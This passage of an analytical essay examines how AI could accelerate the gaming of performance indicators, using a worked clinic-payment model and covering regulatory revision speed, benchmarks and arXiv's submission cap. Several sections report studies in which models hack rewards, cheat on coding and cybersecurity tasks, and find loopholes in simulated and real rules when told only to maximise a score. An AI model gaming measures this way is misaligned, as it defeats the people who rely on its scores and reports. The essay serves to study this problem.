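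If the reward drives half of the clinic's behaviour (λ = 0.5), blood pressure has an effective weight of 1 and depression a weight of 0.5. When each output is the square root of the effort spent on it, the clinic maximises its own objective by dividing effort in proportion to the squared weights, here 1 to 0.25, so depression gets 20 percent of the effort.

| λ | Effort on the unmeasured task | Measured output | Unmeasured output | Total value |
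|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.09 |

The ministry sees only the measured output, which rises by about 41 percent from the top of the table to the bottom, while total value falls by about 23 percent.

Wang and Huang treat λ as a description of behaviour, which a researcher could estimate by comparing what an agent does with and without evaluation. The caseworkers in Corpus Christi who favoured people with poor job prospects, against their centre's interest, behaved like agents with a low λ. Software told only to raise the recorded share would behave like one with a λ close to 1. A clinic that replaced its staff with such software could therefore neglect unmeasured work much more, even if the software were no better than the staff at finding gaps in the measure.

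Wang and Huang's distortion index is a task's effective weight divided by its true value. In the model, an agent is most likely to neglect the tasks with the lowest index. A ministry knows its own payment formula, so it could rank tasks by this index before the first payment, although it would have to estimate λ and decide how much it values each task.

### More capacity or better gaming

If AI quadruples the clinic's budget and changes nothing else, the clinic at λ = 0.5 still puts 80 percent of its effort into blood pressure and 20 percent into depression, but both outputs double. Total value rises from 1.34 to 2.68. Even the neglected task produces 0.89, more than the 0.71 it would have produced under a perfect split of the old budget.

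This supports the sceptics, because a more powerful agent can optimize a badly chosen measure and still leave everyone better off. The result is less reassuring when the reward dominates. At λ = 0.9, the clinic needs only 1.67 times the original budget to bring total value back to 1.41, but about 50 times to bring its work on depression back to 0.71.

The shares stay fixed because both outputs follow a square-root curve. If returns diminished more slowly on the measured task than on the unmeasured one, a larger budget would shift the split further towards the measured task. Other curves would shift it towards the unmeasured task.

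The example also leaves out gaming, which is most of this subject, because all the measured output so far has been real care. We can include it by giving the clinic a third activity, such as removing difficult patients from the list, which raises the score but has no value to the ministry. Effort e spent on this activity adds s√e to the score, where s is how productive gaming is. With λ at 0.5 and the budget back at 1, the results are as follows.

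| Productivity of gaming (s) | Effort spent on gaming | Score | Total real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 17% | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 44% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 76% | 3.93 | 0.65 |

Better gaming raises the score and lowers real value. But if AI lets the clinic do four times as much with each hour in all three activities, the effect is the same as a larger budget. It divides its time the same way, and real value doubles. The harm from stronger search depends on whether, and by how much, AI improves gaming more than real work.

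### Why more tools may mean less coverage

Wang and Huang also argue that AI agents will become harder to evaluate as they gain tools, meaning other programs they can operate. A clinic's agent might search patient records, book appointments and send messages. The ministry could check whether the agent uses each tool properly, but some failures appear only when it combines them. For example, the agent might search the records for patients who are likely to pass and send reminders only to them, even though the search and the messages both work well.

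With T tools there are T(T − 1)/2 pairs. If a fraction p of those pairs interact, an evaluator has at least T + pT(T − 1)/2 things to check. Suppose every pair interacts and the ministry can fund five checks for each tool. With 10 tools it can cover 50 of the 55 things to check, or 91 percent. With 50 tools it can cover 250 of 1,275, or about 20 percent, and with 100 tools about 10 percent. Coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, and Wang and Huang consider that growth unsustainable.

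This conclusion depends on p staying constant as the number of tools grows. If each new tool interacted with only three others, it would add four things to check, and the ministry's five checks per tool would be enough. An appointment system and a drug-ordering system, for example, may have little to do with each other. The calculation also gives every aspect equal weight, though a ministry would check the most important ones first. Wang and Huang accept that the number of aspects depends on how the analyst divides up the work.

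Effort spent on measured work can also improve unmeasured work. A nurse who sees more patients about their blood pressure will notice some who are depressed. Wang and Huang say such spillovers reduce the distortion but don't remove it.

They argue that scoring the whole result at once, instead of checking each aspect, gives the agent only one direction in which to improve, however sophisticated the evaluator is. This seems too strong. If the ministry paid the clinic for the sum of its two outputs, the reward would value both tasks equally and the clinic would split its effort evenly. The difficulty is getting a single number that follows the goal, which took a seven-year experiment in the case of job training.

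The paper contains no experiments, but it suggests giving the same AI model more and more tools and testing whether unmeasured aspects of its work get worse. It also conjectures, without a complete proof, that sufficiently capable agents will start to degrade the evaluation itself.

### When a higher score means a worse result

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested whether more optimization can make the true result worse. They trained agents on flawed scores in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, blood-sugar control and a video game. More capable agents often scored higher than weaker ones but did worse on the true goal. In one traffic simulation, the score was average speed. Small networks learned to help cars merge onto a highway, while larger ones learned to hold cars back at the entrance, which kept traffic on the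 highway moving quickly.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). A reward model is an AI model that predicts which answers people will prefer, and developers use its scores to train another model. Asking people to rate every answer would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used the scores of one large reward model in place of human ratings. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, then optimized answers to score well on the smaller models. As optimization increased, the large model's scores usually rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

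The simplest way to optimize is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in the true score from this method was about d(a − bd), where d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers, and a and b depend on the reward model. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.3, choosing the best of 10 answers gives a gain of 0.76. The gain peaks at 0.83 with about 43 answers, then drops to 0.66 with 1,000 and 0.40 with 10,000.

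Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, did better, so a better measure can withstand more optimization. Gao and colleagues also found that a larger model trained against the same flawed score did not over-optimize more than a smaller one. That result goes against the claim that stronger AI always games more, and is hard to reconcile with the traffic simulation. The two studies varied capability in different settings, and neither used anything close to a current model.

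Later work has found the problem in newer training methods and in real training tasks. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that the true quality of answers also rises and then falls when developers train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about possible ways to cheat, and the model then used them in coding tasks from the company's own training. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks. These results show that greater capability has not removed the problem. They don't show where true quality would peak for a hospital or a school, because finding that peak requires a trustworthy measure of health or learning to compare with the indicator.

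### Searching for loopholes in simulated rules

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would find loopholes in 72 simulated rule systems, called SocioHack, when its only instruction was to score well. This is the closest experiment to a test on real public rules.

They based 32 of the systems on real regulations, in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration, that authorities later amended to close loopholes. They removed the amendments and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 contain planted loopholes of kinds described in earlier research. The final 20 move those loopholes into invented worlds.

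The model reads the rules and the scoring scheme and writes a plan. A second model translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their effects and calculates a score. The planning model never sees that list or the rules that determine the effects. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model towards outputs that score well. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a restriction, or patch, to close it, and training continued.

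They compared this with three methods that use the same number of attempts but leave the model unchanged. In repeated sampling, the model generates many plans at once. Repeated prompting gives the model each new patch before it tries again. Evolutionary search combines and alters earlier attempts. The table gives the share of known loopholes each method found.

| Method | Real rules, amendments removed | Planted loopholes | Planted loopholes in invented worlds |
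|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Repeated sampling | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Evolutionary search | 53% | 52% | 59% |

Training helped on the real rules, but the untrained model could already find more than half of the loopholes through repeated sampling. On the planted sets, training had no advantage over the best alternative, and in the invented worlds it did clearly worse than repeated sampling. Liu and colleagues suggest that each of these systems has one main weakness, so persistent search soon has little left to find.

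The model may also have reproduced some of the real loopholes from its training data, because the cases are public. In the simulation based on American drug patents, the first patches matched a 2003 law and a 2013 Supreme Court decision, and later ones resembled bills that Congress has not passed. A model trained on text about drug-patent reform could have produced a similar list. Memory is a weaker explanation for the results in the invented worlds, where every method found about half of the loopholes or more. However, the general patterns in those worlds came from published research.

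These results all came from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that is small by current standards. After the same training, four other open models, two with fewer than ten billion parameters, found 46 to 52 percent of the real loopholes. Liu and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, which may do better.

For five of the real rule systems, the process continued to 100 rounds. The model kept finding loopholes, from 12 under a basketball salary cap to 65 in airline ticketing. Later plans often relied on the same weakness as earlier ones, reworded to comply with the latest patch. But the highest score came by the halfway point in all five systems, and in four of them none of the model's plans passed in the last round. The patches did not end gaming, but they seem to have made it much less rewarding.

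The simulated authorities could also do less than real ones. Their patches ban some conduct but leave the scoring scheme alone, and Liu and colleagues say that exploitation will continue unless a patch repairs the scoring itself. The US Department of Labor tried such a repair in 1990 by moving from closing-day to follow-up indicators. SocioHack provides evidence that adding prohibitions to a bad measure can go on indefinitely, but it does not show that an institution cannot find a better measure.

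Several obvious safeguards performed poorly. The model often refused when researchers asked for loopholes outright, but almost never when they asked it to maximize a score under the same rules. It is therefore unlikely to object to the method if a clinic manager asks only for a higher score. When it reviewed its own plans, it flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes it had found. Making penalties up to 20 times as large delayed the first discovery but barely changed how many loopholes the model eventually found.

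Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as an estimate of real damage. An AI model judged whether each plan matched a known loophole, though it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled cases. The answer key contains only the loopholes that authorities noticed. The simulation returns a score immediately and lets the model try again without penalty, whereas a clinic may wait months for its results and lose its reputation if someone exposes its gaming.

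### Searching for loopholes in real tax law

Tax law is a harder test, because a strategy has to work under hundreds of thousands of pages of real law. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, assembled 36 known American strategies for reducing tax. Most came from a public list of schemes that the tax authority, the IRS, has identified as abusive. The IRS deliberately describes these schemes vaguely, and an expert needed at least nine hours to reconstruct and check each one.

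The researchers gave two models from 2024 the relevant law, a client's situation and the client's goal, and asked for a complete strategy. A tax expert graded the answers. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a workable strategy in 11 of 36 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in 7. One of o1-preview's strategies appeared to be entirely new. In a later article for tax specialists, *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025), the researchers judged that this strategy would probably lose in court and posed little danger to the Treasury.

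The researchers gave three models from 2025 narrower tasks. When they removed one step from a known strategy, the models supplied the right step only about half the time at best. The models also judged strategies poorly. After the researchers altered all 36 strategies so that none could work, OpenAI's o3 still called 12 of them potentially viable, Google's Gemini 2.5 called 14 and Anthropic's Claude 4 called 20. When the models graded the complete strategies from the earlier test, their grades correlated only weakly to moderately with the expert's (0.30 to 0.48).

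A taxpayer gains less from AI-generated strategies when it is hard to tell which ones work. The two older models produced 18 workable strategies in 72 attempts, but someone still had to pick out the 18. If only an expert can do that, AI has saved the work of thinking up strategies but left most of the work of checking them. Many social indicators lack this protection. A clinic that tries a new way of recording blood pressure can see within weeks, without an expert, whether its pass rate has gone up.

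More recent models provide some evidence, though nobody appears to have repeated the test with 36 strategies. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, quotes researchers who used language models to search German law and found what they call "a substantial number" of vulnerabilities that, as far as they know, nobody had recorded before. They have published only a selection that they believe would not cause serious harm.

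The same researchers say that courts defeat most such exploits through interpretation, so a gap in the wording is often useless in practice. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents*, describes a stricter standard proposed by Sadler and Sherburn. To count as a "legal zero-day", a flaw must be a new discovery from outside the legal system, take effect before any court can act, cause significant harm and take a long time to fix. Probably few of the gaps a model finds would qualify. But when a ministry pays clinics by formula, no judge reviews the recorded number before payment, so a clinic can still earn its bonus with a weak argument that would fail in court.

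### Whether real work improves as quickly

These experiments test only gaming. SocioHack rewards the score alone, and a tax shelter has no underlying goal to advance, so neither can show how much the same models would help a clinic treat its patients or a centre train its clients. The results above are therefore consistent with AI improving public services more than it improves gaming.

Whether AI speeds up gaming more than real improvement probably depends on the service. Suppose a clinic needs 150 hours to find 50 patients on the wrong drugs and change their treatment. AI can eliminate the 50 hours spent searching records, but staff still spend 100 hours seeing the patients, so the work becomes 1.5 times as fast. The clinic could also raise its score by excluding difficult patients from the measure. Choosing the names and writing the justifications used to take 30 hours, and AI can do nearly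 all of that.

In the earlier example, real value is 1.22 when s = 1. If AI makes both kinds of real care 1.5 times as fast and gaming 6 times as fast, cutting those 30 hours of gaming work to 5, the gain and the loss cancel and real value stays at 1.22. With the same speedup in care, making gaming 24 times as fast cuts the work to 75 minutes, and real value falls to 0.80. If gaming speeds up by less than a factor of 6, patients are better off than before, even though the clinic games more.

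Gaming has an advantage over real improvement when improvement requires physical work and the score depends on records, as in this clinic. When a service consists mostly of information, such as matching job-seekers with vacancies, AI can also speed up more of the real work. Whoever revises the measure can also reduce gaming's advantage by rewarding something that real help raises, as the follow-up indicators in job training partly did.

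### Who could already afford to search

Large organizations have always been able to pay people to find loopholes. Many American tax lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour, according to Blair-Stanek and colleagues, and their clients can save far more than that. *Tax-slashing strategy popularized by largest hedge fund faces IRS crackdown* (Natarajan, 2026) describes a recent strategy, popularized by the investment firm AQR, that reduces wealthy people's tax on ordinary income, and the authorities have signalled that they may clamp down on it. Tax systems and banking rules still work after a long history of such searches, which suggests that expert search alone isn't enough to defeat institutions. For firms like these, AI may add only modestly to the search they already pay for.

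AI could make gaming a measure worthwhile for small organizations that can't currently justify the cost of expert advice. *Can we rely on law*, a July 2026 post on LessWrong written partly in response to SocioHack, argues that many areas of law work only because hiring lawyers to get around them costs too much. Suppose a clinic could earn an extra $6,000 by gaming its blood-pressure target but would need nine hours of advice at $1,000 an hour to learn how. It would lose $3,000, so it doesn't bother. If AI cuts the total cost of the advice to $50, the clinic gains $5,950.

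But if one adviser can sell the same trick to all 500 clinics, each clinic's share of a $9,000 bill is only $18. High fees therefore never protected an indicator from tricks that work everywhere, although selling a trick widely risks drawing the reviser's attention to it. Fees gave more protection against tricks that depend on a particular clinic's patients or records, because an adviser has to work those out separately for each client. AI makes that tailoring cheap, so it will probably increase gaming most where the sums at stake were too small to attract an expert.

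## Speed: gaming time against revision time

Cheap advice lets more clinics game an indicator and start sooner. How much damage this does depends on how long the ministry takes to introduce the next version. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how the two delays interact.

Suppose an indicator is fully informative until gaming time runs out, and then useless until the reviser replaces it. The share of its life during which it is informative is

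informative share = gaming time ÷ revision time

up to a maximum of 1.

| Case | Gaming time | Revision time | Informative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3 years | 5 years | 60% |
| AI speeds up gaming only | 1 month | 5 years | Under 2% |
| AI makes both ten times as fast | 0.3 years | 0.5 years | 60% |
| The same, but two years of revision cannot be shortened | 0.3 years | 2.3 years | 13% |

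When both sides speed up equally, the ministry is no worse off, so the outcome depends on their relative speed. The last row is more realistic, because some steps in a revision take a fixed time. A ministry may have to wait for a full year of data, or hold a consultation whose length the law sets.

These fixed steps matter more as everything else gets faster. If AI makes every other step k times as fast, the share is 3 ÷ (2k + 3), which is 13 percent when k is 10 and 1.5 percent when k is 100. When k is 10, a ministry could raise the share only from 13 to 15 percent by doing all its flexible work instantly, but to 23 percent by cutting the two fixed years to one.

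Gaming can have fixed steps too. A clinic that learns its score once a year cannot check every week whether a new trick worked. If one of the original three years of gaming time is a fixed delay like this, a tenfold speedup of the other two leaves gaming time at 1.2 years, and the share is 52 percent instead of 13.

Real indicators lose their value gradually. If they lost it steadily over the gaming time, the indicator's average value would be half the share in each row, but the comparison between rows would be the same.

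### What replacing a measure achieves

The calculation assumes that a new version forces everyone who games the old one to start over. *Learning to Game the System* (Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos, 2020) presents an economic model of why that might happen and how often an institution should issue a new version.

In the model, a firm wants a worker to do two tasks but cannot observe either one directly. It sees whether the job as a whole succeeded, and it has a performance measure that is more sensitive to one of the tasks. At first, neither the firm nor the worker knows which one. A worker who skips a task saves effort but risks being caught and fired. If nobody notices, the worker learns which task the measure misses and can skip it again.

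Suppose a worker who does only the sensitive task gets away with it 80 percent of the time, and one who does only the other task always gets caught. A worker who has to guess which task to do succeeds 40 percent of the time, so knowing the measure doubles the chance of success.

Each new measure has a blind spot unrelated to the last one. Replacing the measure therefore makes the worker's knowledge of the old blind spot useless, even if the new measure is no better. In the model, replacement costs money, and its only benefit is changing the worker's incentives.

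Whether replacing the measure is worthwhile depends on how much the firm and the worker value their future together. If they value it highly, the worker has too much to lose by shirking, and the firm never needs to replace the measure. If they value it very little, no policy makes the worker do both tasks. Between these extremes, if replacement costs the firm little enough, the best policy is to replace the measure at random, with the same probability at the end of every period, whether or not the worker has gamed it. The worker then never starts gaming, because what they learned might be useless by the next period.

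The probability of replacement has to stay constant. If a firm replaced its measure often at first and then stopped, it would discourage early gaming, but the worker could wait until the replacements stopped and then learn to game the measure.

A simplified example shows how this deterrent works. Suppose a clinic could earn an extra $6,000 a year by gaming its blood-pressure target, but would have to spend $10,000 on trial and error to find out how. If there is a one-in-five chance at the end of each year that the ministry replaces the measure, the trick will last four more years on average and earn $24,000, so the clinic goes ahead. If the chance is one in two, the trick will last one more year on average and earn $6,000, so the clinic doesn't try.

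Suppose AI cuts the cost of learning the trick to $50. To make the trick unprofitable, the ministry would need a chance of over 99 percent of replacing the measure each year. Random replacement works by deterring people from investing in knowledge, so it loses most of its effect when the knowledge costs almost nothing.

Li and colleagues also consider workers who learn how a measure works through experience, without shirking. If this is the main way people learn, the firm's best policy is to keep the measure for a fixed number of periods and then replace it, accepting some gaming towards the end. Replacing it earlier would be wasteful because few people would have worked it out yet. Li and colleagues think this may explain why the US Department of Labor waited until job-training centres were gaming its measures before it changed them.

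AI probably pushes social indicators towards this case, since a clinic can give a model the payment rules and learn their weaknesses before trying anything. Suppose that each year 10 percent of the clinics that don't yet know a trick discover it. After five years, 41 percent will know it. If half of the remaining clinics discover it each year instead, 41 percent will know it before the first year is over.

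The ministry should then replace the measure sooner, but it has to pay for each replacement. If a new version costs $2 million, replacing it every five years costs $400,000 a year, while replacing it annually costs $2 million a year. If the clinics can learn to game each new version within weeks, even annual replacement gives the ministry only a few weeks of ungamed scores a year. At some point the ministry would do better to stop attaching money to the measure.

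A reviser can avoid some of this burden by leaving part of the measure undecided until it is too late to game. For example, Courty and Marschke proposed checking job trainees' employment on a random day, and no amount of search can reveal that day before it is chosen.

Li and colleagues suggest that a firm could find the right rate of replacement through experiment, raising it when workers perform badly and lowering it when they perform well. But a ministry that needs years to introduce each version will get few trials, and AI may change how fast people learn to game an indicator before the ministry finishes them.

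### Who adapts faster

The economist Edward Kane describes bank regulation as a "regulatory dialectic", in which a regulator imposes a rule, banks find ways around it, and the regulator responds with a new rule that starts the next round. In *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (2013), he writes that avoidance happens "rapidly and creatively", while new regulation usually takes considerable time.

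In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, Kane (1981) proposed that bank managers adapt more efficiently than their regulators. When technology and markets change faster and less predictably, banks respond sooner and regulators later. In the calculation above, if gaming time fell from three years to 18 months while revision time rose from five years to seven, the informative share would drop from 60 to 21 percent.

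One reason Kane gives for regulators' slowness is that they hesitate to close a loophole until they have seen its effects, and by then many people may depend on it. The US government, for example, insures each customer's deposits at a bank up to a limit, which was $250,000 when Kane wrote in 2013. A company called Promontory set up a network to divide large deposits among its member banks, so that a single customer could insure as much as $50 million. Over 3,000 institutions joined. Kane concluded that a practice on this scale acquires something like squatters' rights, because authorities do not want to undo it.

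Fast gaming can lengthen revision time. If ten clinics exclude difficult patients from a blood-pressure measure, the health ministry can ban the practice and upset ten managers. If AI spreads the practice to 400 clinics within a month, many of them will have budgeted for the extra money from higher scores, and the same ban will become a political fight.

Regulators also slow down when a change would help some of the parties they oversee and hurt others. But Kane argued in *Regulatory Policy for a Changing Financial Services Industry* that several regulators with overlapping powers adapt sooner than a single regulator would, because an agency that responds badly loses firms, and eventually budget, to its rivals. Most social indicators lack this pressure, since a hospital, for example, cannot usually choose a different health ministry to measure it.

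Kane's hypothesis about who adapts faster concerned American banking in the 1960s and 1970s, and banks have more money for lawyers and lobbyists than most clinics or schools do. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short* describes much the same mismatch in modern finance, where markets move quickly and rule-making is still slow and deliberative. Some of that slowness is intentional, because it gives people time to object to a bad rule.

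### A cap on research papers

One recent contest over speed concerns arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. Publications help researchers get jobs and promotions, so paper counts are a target in many fields, and AI makes them easier to raise.

Before AI, few people could write papers fast enough to overload arXiv, and its volunteer moderators restrained the occasional author who submitted far more than others. Boboris (2026), writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, says that this practical limit on submissions is now in doubt. Submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, or about 10 percent a year, and then to 40,363 in September 2026, or about 40 percent a year. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

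On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris called the limit a stopgap while the site develops new standards and improves its moderation tools. arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

The cap may have prevented some submissions even though the total still rose 4 percent. Submissions often rise in the autumn, and in 2024, with no such cap, they went from 20,569 in September to about 24,000 in October. A similar rise in 2026 would have produced about 47,000. However, a single earlier year is weak evidence of what would have happened without the cap.

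The cap also has an obvious loophole, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper and not to the other authors. The day after the announcement, the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get around the cap by taking turns submitting. A group of five could submit ten papers a month this way. Nobody needs AI to find this loophole, and using it takes no extra effort. If most of the growth comes from people who submit only one or two papers a month, the cap will not affect that growth.

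arXiv had already made three other changes in the preceding year, according to Gault (2026), a reporter for 404 Media. Late in 2025, it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review. In January it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and in May it announced year-long bans for people who submitted careless AI-written work. CERN Courier (2026) reports that a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist.

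These changes came only a few months apart, much faster than any revision of the job-training indicators. They restricted particular kinds of submission, but the reward for having more papers stayed the same. That reward comes from universities and funders, and arXiv cannot change it.

More papers may also mean more science. Avasthi (2026), a biologist and critic of the cap, argues that researchers using AI can now go from a question to a result in days, and that the cap ties the pace of science to the hours volunteers can spare. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. A rise in submissions therefore mixes gaming with real productivity, and moderators can tell them apart only by reading the papers.

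SocArXiv, a similar site for the social sciences, gained time by pausing most submissions on AI topics in November 2025. Its director announced a new policy the following March (Cohen, 2026). A pause protects an institution from being overrun while it revises its rules. A health ministry could similarly suspend a bonus that clinics had learned to game, but it couldn't reward good clinics in the meantime.

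### Benchmarks that last for months

AI developers have even more experience with short-lived measures. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models, and a high score can bring a company customers and investment. GLUE, a test of language understanding, was released in 2018, and models passed its human baseline about a year later. GLUE's creators released a harder replacement in 2019, and models passed that test's human baseline by early 2021.

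FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, followed a similar pattern. The best score was about 5 percent when the set launched in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. In the calculation's terms, the benchmark remained informative for about 14 months.

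FrontierMath's Tier 4 stopped being useful mostly because models got better at mathematics. OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and could see many of the problems, so Epoch withheld some to detect training on the answers. A score of 97.6 percent leaves little room for poor results on the withheld problems. AI systems have also solved mathematical problems that had no existing answer to leak. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

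Other high scores come from contamination, which means that test questions or close copies of them were in the training data. Hugh Zhang and colleagues tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) by writing over a thousand new problems to match a widely used set in style and difficulty. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

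Deliberate gaming also happens. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which reached second place. When the version Meta released to the public was ranked later, it placed 32nd. After complaints, LMArena changed its rules within days.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before launching Llama 4. Publishing only the best result inflates the rating. If all 27 variants are equally good and chance moves each one's rating by about 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average.

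Benchmark owners can replace an exhausted benchmark quickly because they need no legislation and don't have to keep scores comparable from year to year. But the new scores may not track useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met the full standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index Epoch compiles from many benchmarks.

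This gap does not prove that OpenAI gamed the benchmarks. Epoch's tasks come from one organization, and another employer's work might rank the models differently. Epoch also found that models relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. Benchmarks with a single correct answer rarely test for these weaknesses, so the index may never have measured them. Either way, someone choosing a research assistant by the index would have thought the two models about equally good. Epoch found the difference through slow grading by people who knew the work.

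### Search engines and spam filters

Some measures stay useful despite constant gaming because their owner can change them at any time. Google ranks web pages by how useful it expects them to be. Companies earn money by ranking highly, and an industry exists to help them do it. Google responds by continually changing the formula. By its own count, it ran over 800,000 experiments in 2022 and made more than 4,000 changes to its search engine, or about 11 a day.

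A case from 2011 shows how fast an owner can act after it detects a problem. The New York Times noticed that the retailer J.C. Penney had ranked first in Google searches for products as varied as dresses and area rugs over the Christmas season. Someone had paid to place thousands of links to its pages on hundreds of websites, many of them unrelated to its products, and Google's formula treated links as a sign of quality. After the newspaper asked about them, Google lowered the company's rankings by hand. In one search for luggage, J.C. Penney fell from first place to 71st in two hours. The links had worked for months before that, so detection took up nearly all of the revision time.

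Constant revision has not stopped people from gaming search rankings. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Janek Bevendorff and colleagues tracked 7,392 product-review searches on three search engines for a year. High-ranking pages tended to use more optimization techniques, carry more paid links and show signs of poorer writing. Google's updates reduced the spam, but the effect was mostly short-lived. The rankings remained useful enough for people to keep using them, which may be the most any institution can achieve while others keep looking for new ways to game its indicators.

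Email filters do better. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day. At that rate, up to about 15 million unwanted messages still get through each day. Many recipients press a button to report them, and the filter learns from those reports. Spammers cannot easily control the reports, because they come from the people being spammed.

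Google can keep its ranking formula secret, test a change on a small share of users and withdraw it the next day. It owes most websites no explanation. A health ministry has few of these advantages. Clinics need to know in advance what the ministry will pay for, and they could reasonably object if it changed the rules halfway through the year. The ministry also needs figures it can compare over time, and it gets most of its data from the clinics themselves.

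Even Google slows down when other organizations have to do some of the work. In October 2023 it announced new authentication rules for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users, and gave senders until February 2024 to prepare. Search and spam filtering show that computers can revise a measure as fast as others game it, but only where a single owner can act without anyone else's agreement.

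### How quickly gamers adopt AI

Gaming time also depends on how soon people start using AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. Companies have to build products around new methods, people have to learn to use them, and organizations have to change how they work. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the flow of work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety requirements to slow adoption further in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous.

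If they are right, the clinics that might game an indicator will be slow too. A clinic has to buy software, connect it to patient records, train staff and get legal approval. These delays would add a fixed amount of time to gaming, which would protect an indicator as annual scores do.

Evidence from 2026 supports part of this argument. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that students in 18 Tennessee middle schools seldom used an AI tutor. Utah has allowed an AI system to issue new acne prescriptions, but a physician must approve every one for the first 100 patients (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

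Research papers show the opposite pattern. Submissions to arXiv doubled in two years, and those in its AI category grew more than sixfold. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI. A researcher can start using a model in an afternoon, without an employer having to redesign anything, and gets personal credit for the resulting paper. Much of this use is legitimate research, but people who only want a longer list of publications can use models just as easily.

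Gaming an indicator also requires much less use of AI than ordinary work does. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, although it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Low usage is good evidence that AI has not yet transformed production, but much weaker evidence about gaming, because a clinic manager may need only one conversation with a model to learn which patients to exclude. Staff can then use that method for years without using AI again.

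Slow adoption also protects an average better than a ranking. Suppose 25 of the 500 clinics use AI to raise their recorded share by 10 percentage points, and the rest do nothing. The national average rises by only half a point, so it remains a fair guide to blood pressure across the country. But a ranking of the clinics could already be misleading. If the ministry pays a bonus to the 50 highest-scoring clinics, those 25 could take half the bonuses.

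AI will probably shorten gaming time first where one person has a direct stake in the score and can raise it by producing text or choosing records. Publication counts and written applications are examples. Indicators that people can game only by reorganizing a whole hospital or school should last longer, because the organization has to change before its score does.

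## Correlated behaviour: when many users rely on the same models

If only 25 of the 500 clinics game the blood-pressure measure, the ministry can compare them with the 475 that don't. Suppose the 25 exclude 18 percent of their patients while the rest exclude about 8 percent. An analyst could find the 25 in a spreadsheet within minutes. But if all 500 clinics ask the same AI model for advice and exclude 18 percent, none of them stands out. Courty and Marschke's test for gaming would miss this too.

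Computer scientists call this reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". It hides gaming from anyone who compares clinics and weakens the protection against error that a national average normally gives.

### Errors that don't cancel out

Every clinic's recorded share is a little wrong. Staff at one clinic round readings up, staff at another round them down, and across 500 clinics most of these errors cancel. Errors that move together cancel much less. If each of n clinics has an error with variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two clinics' errors, the variance of the average error is

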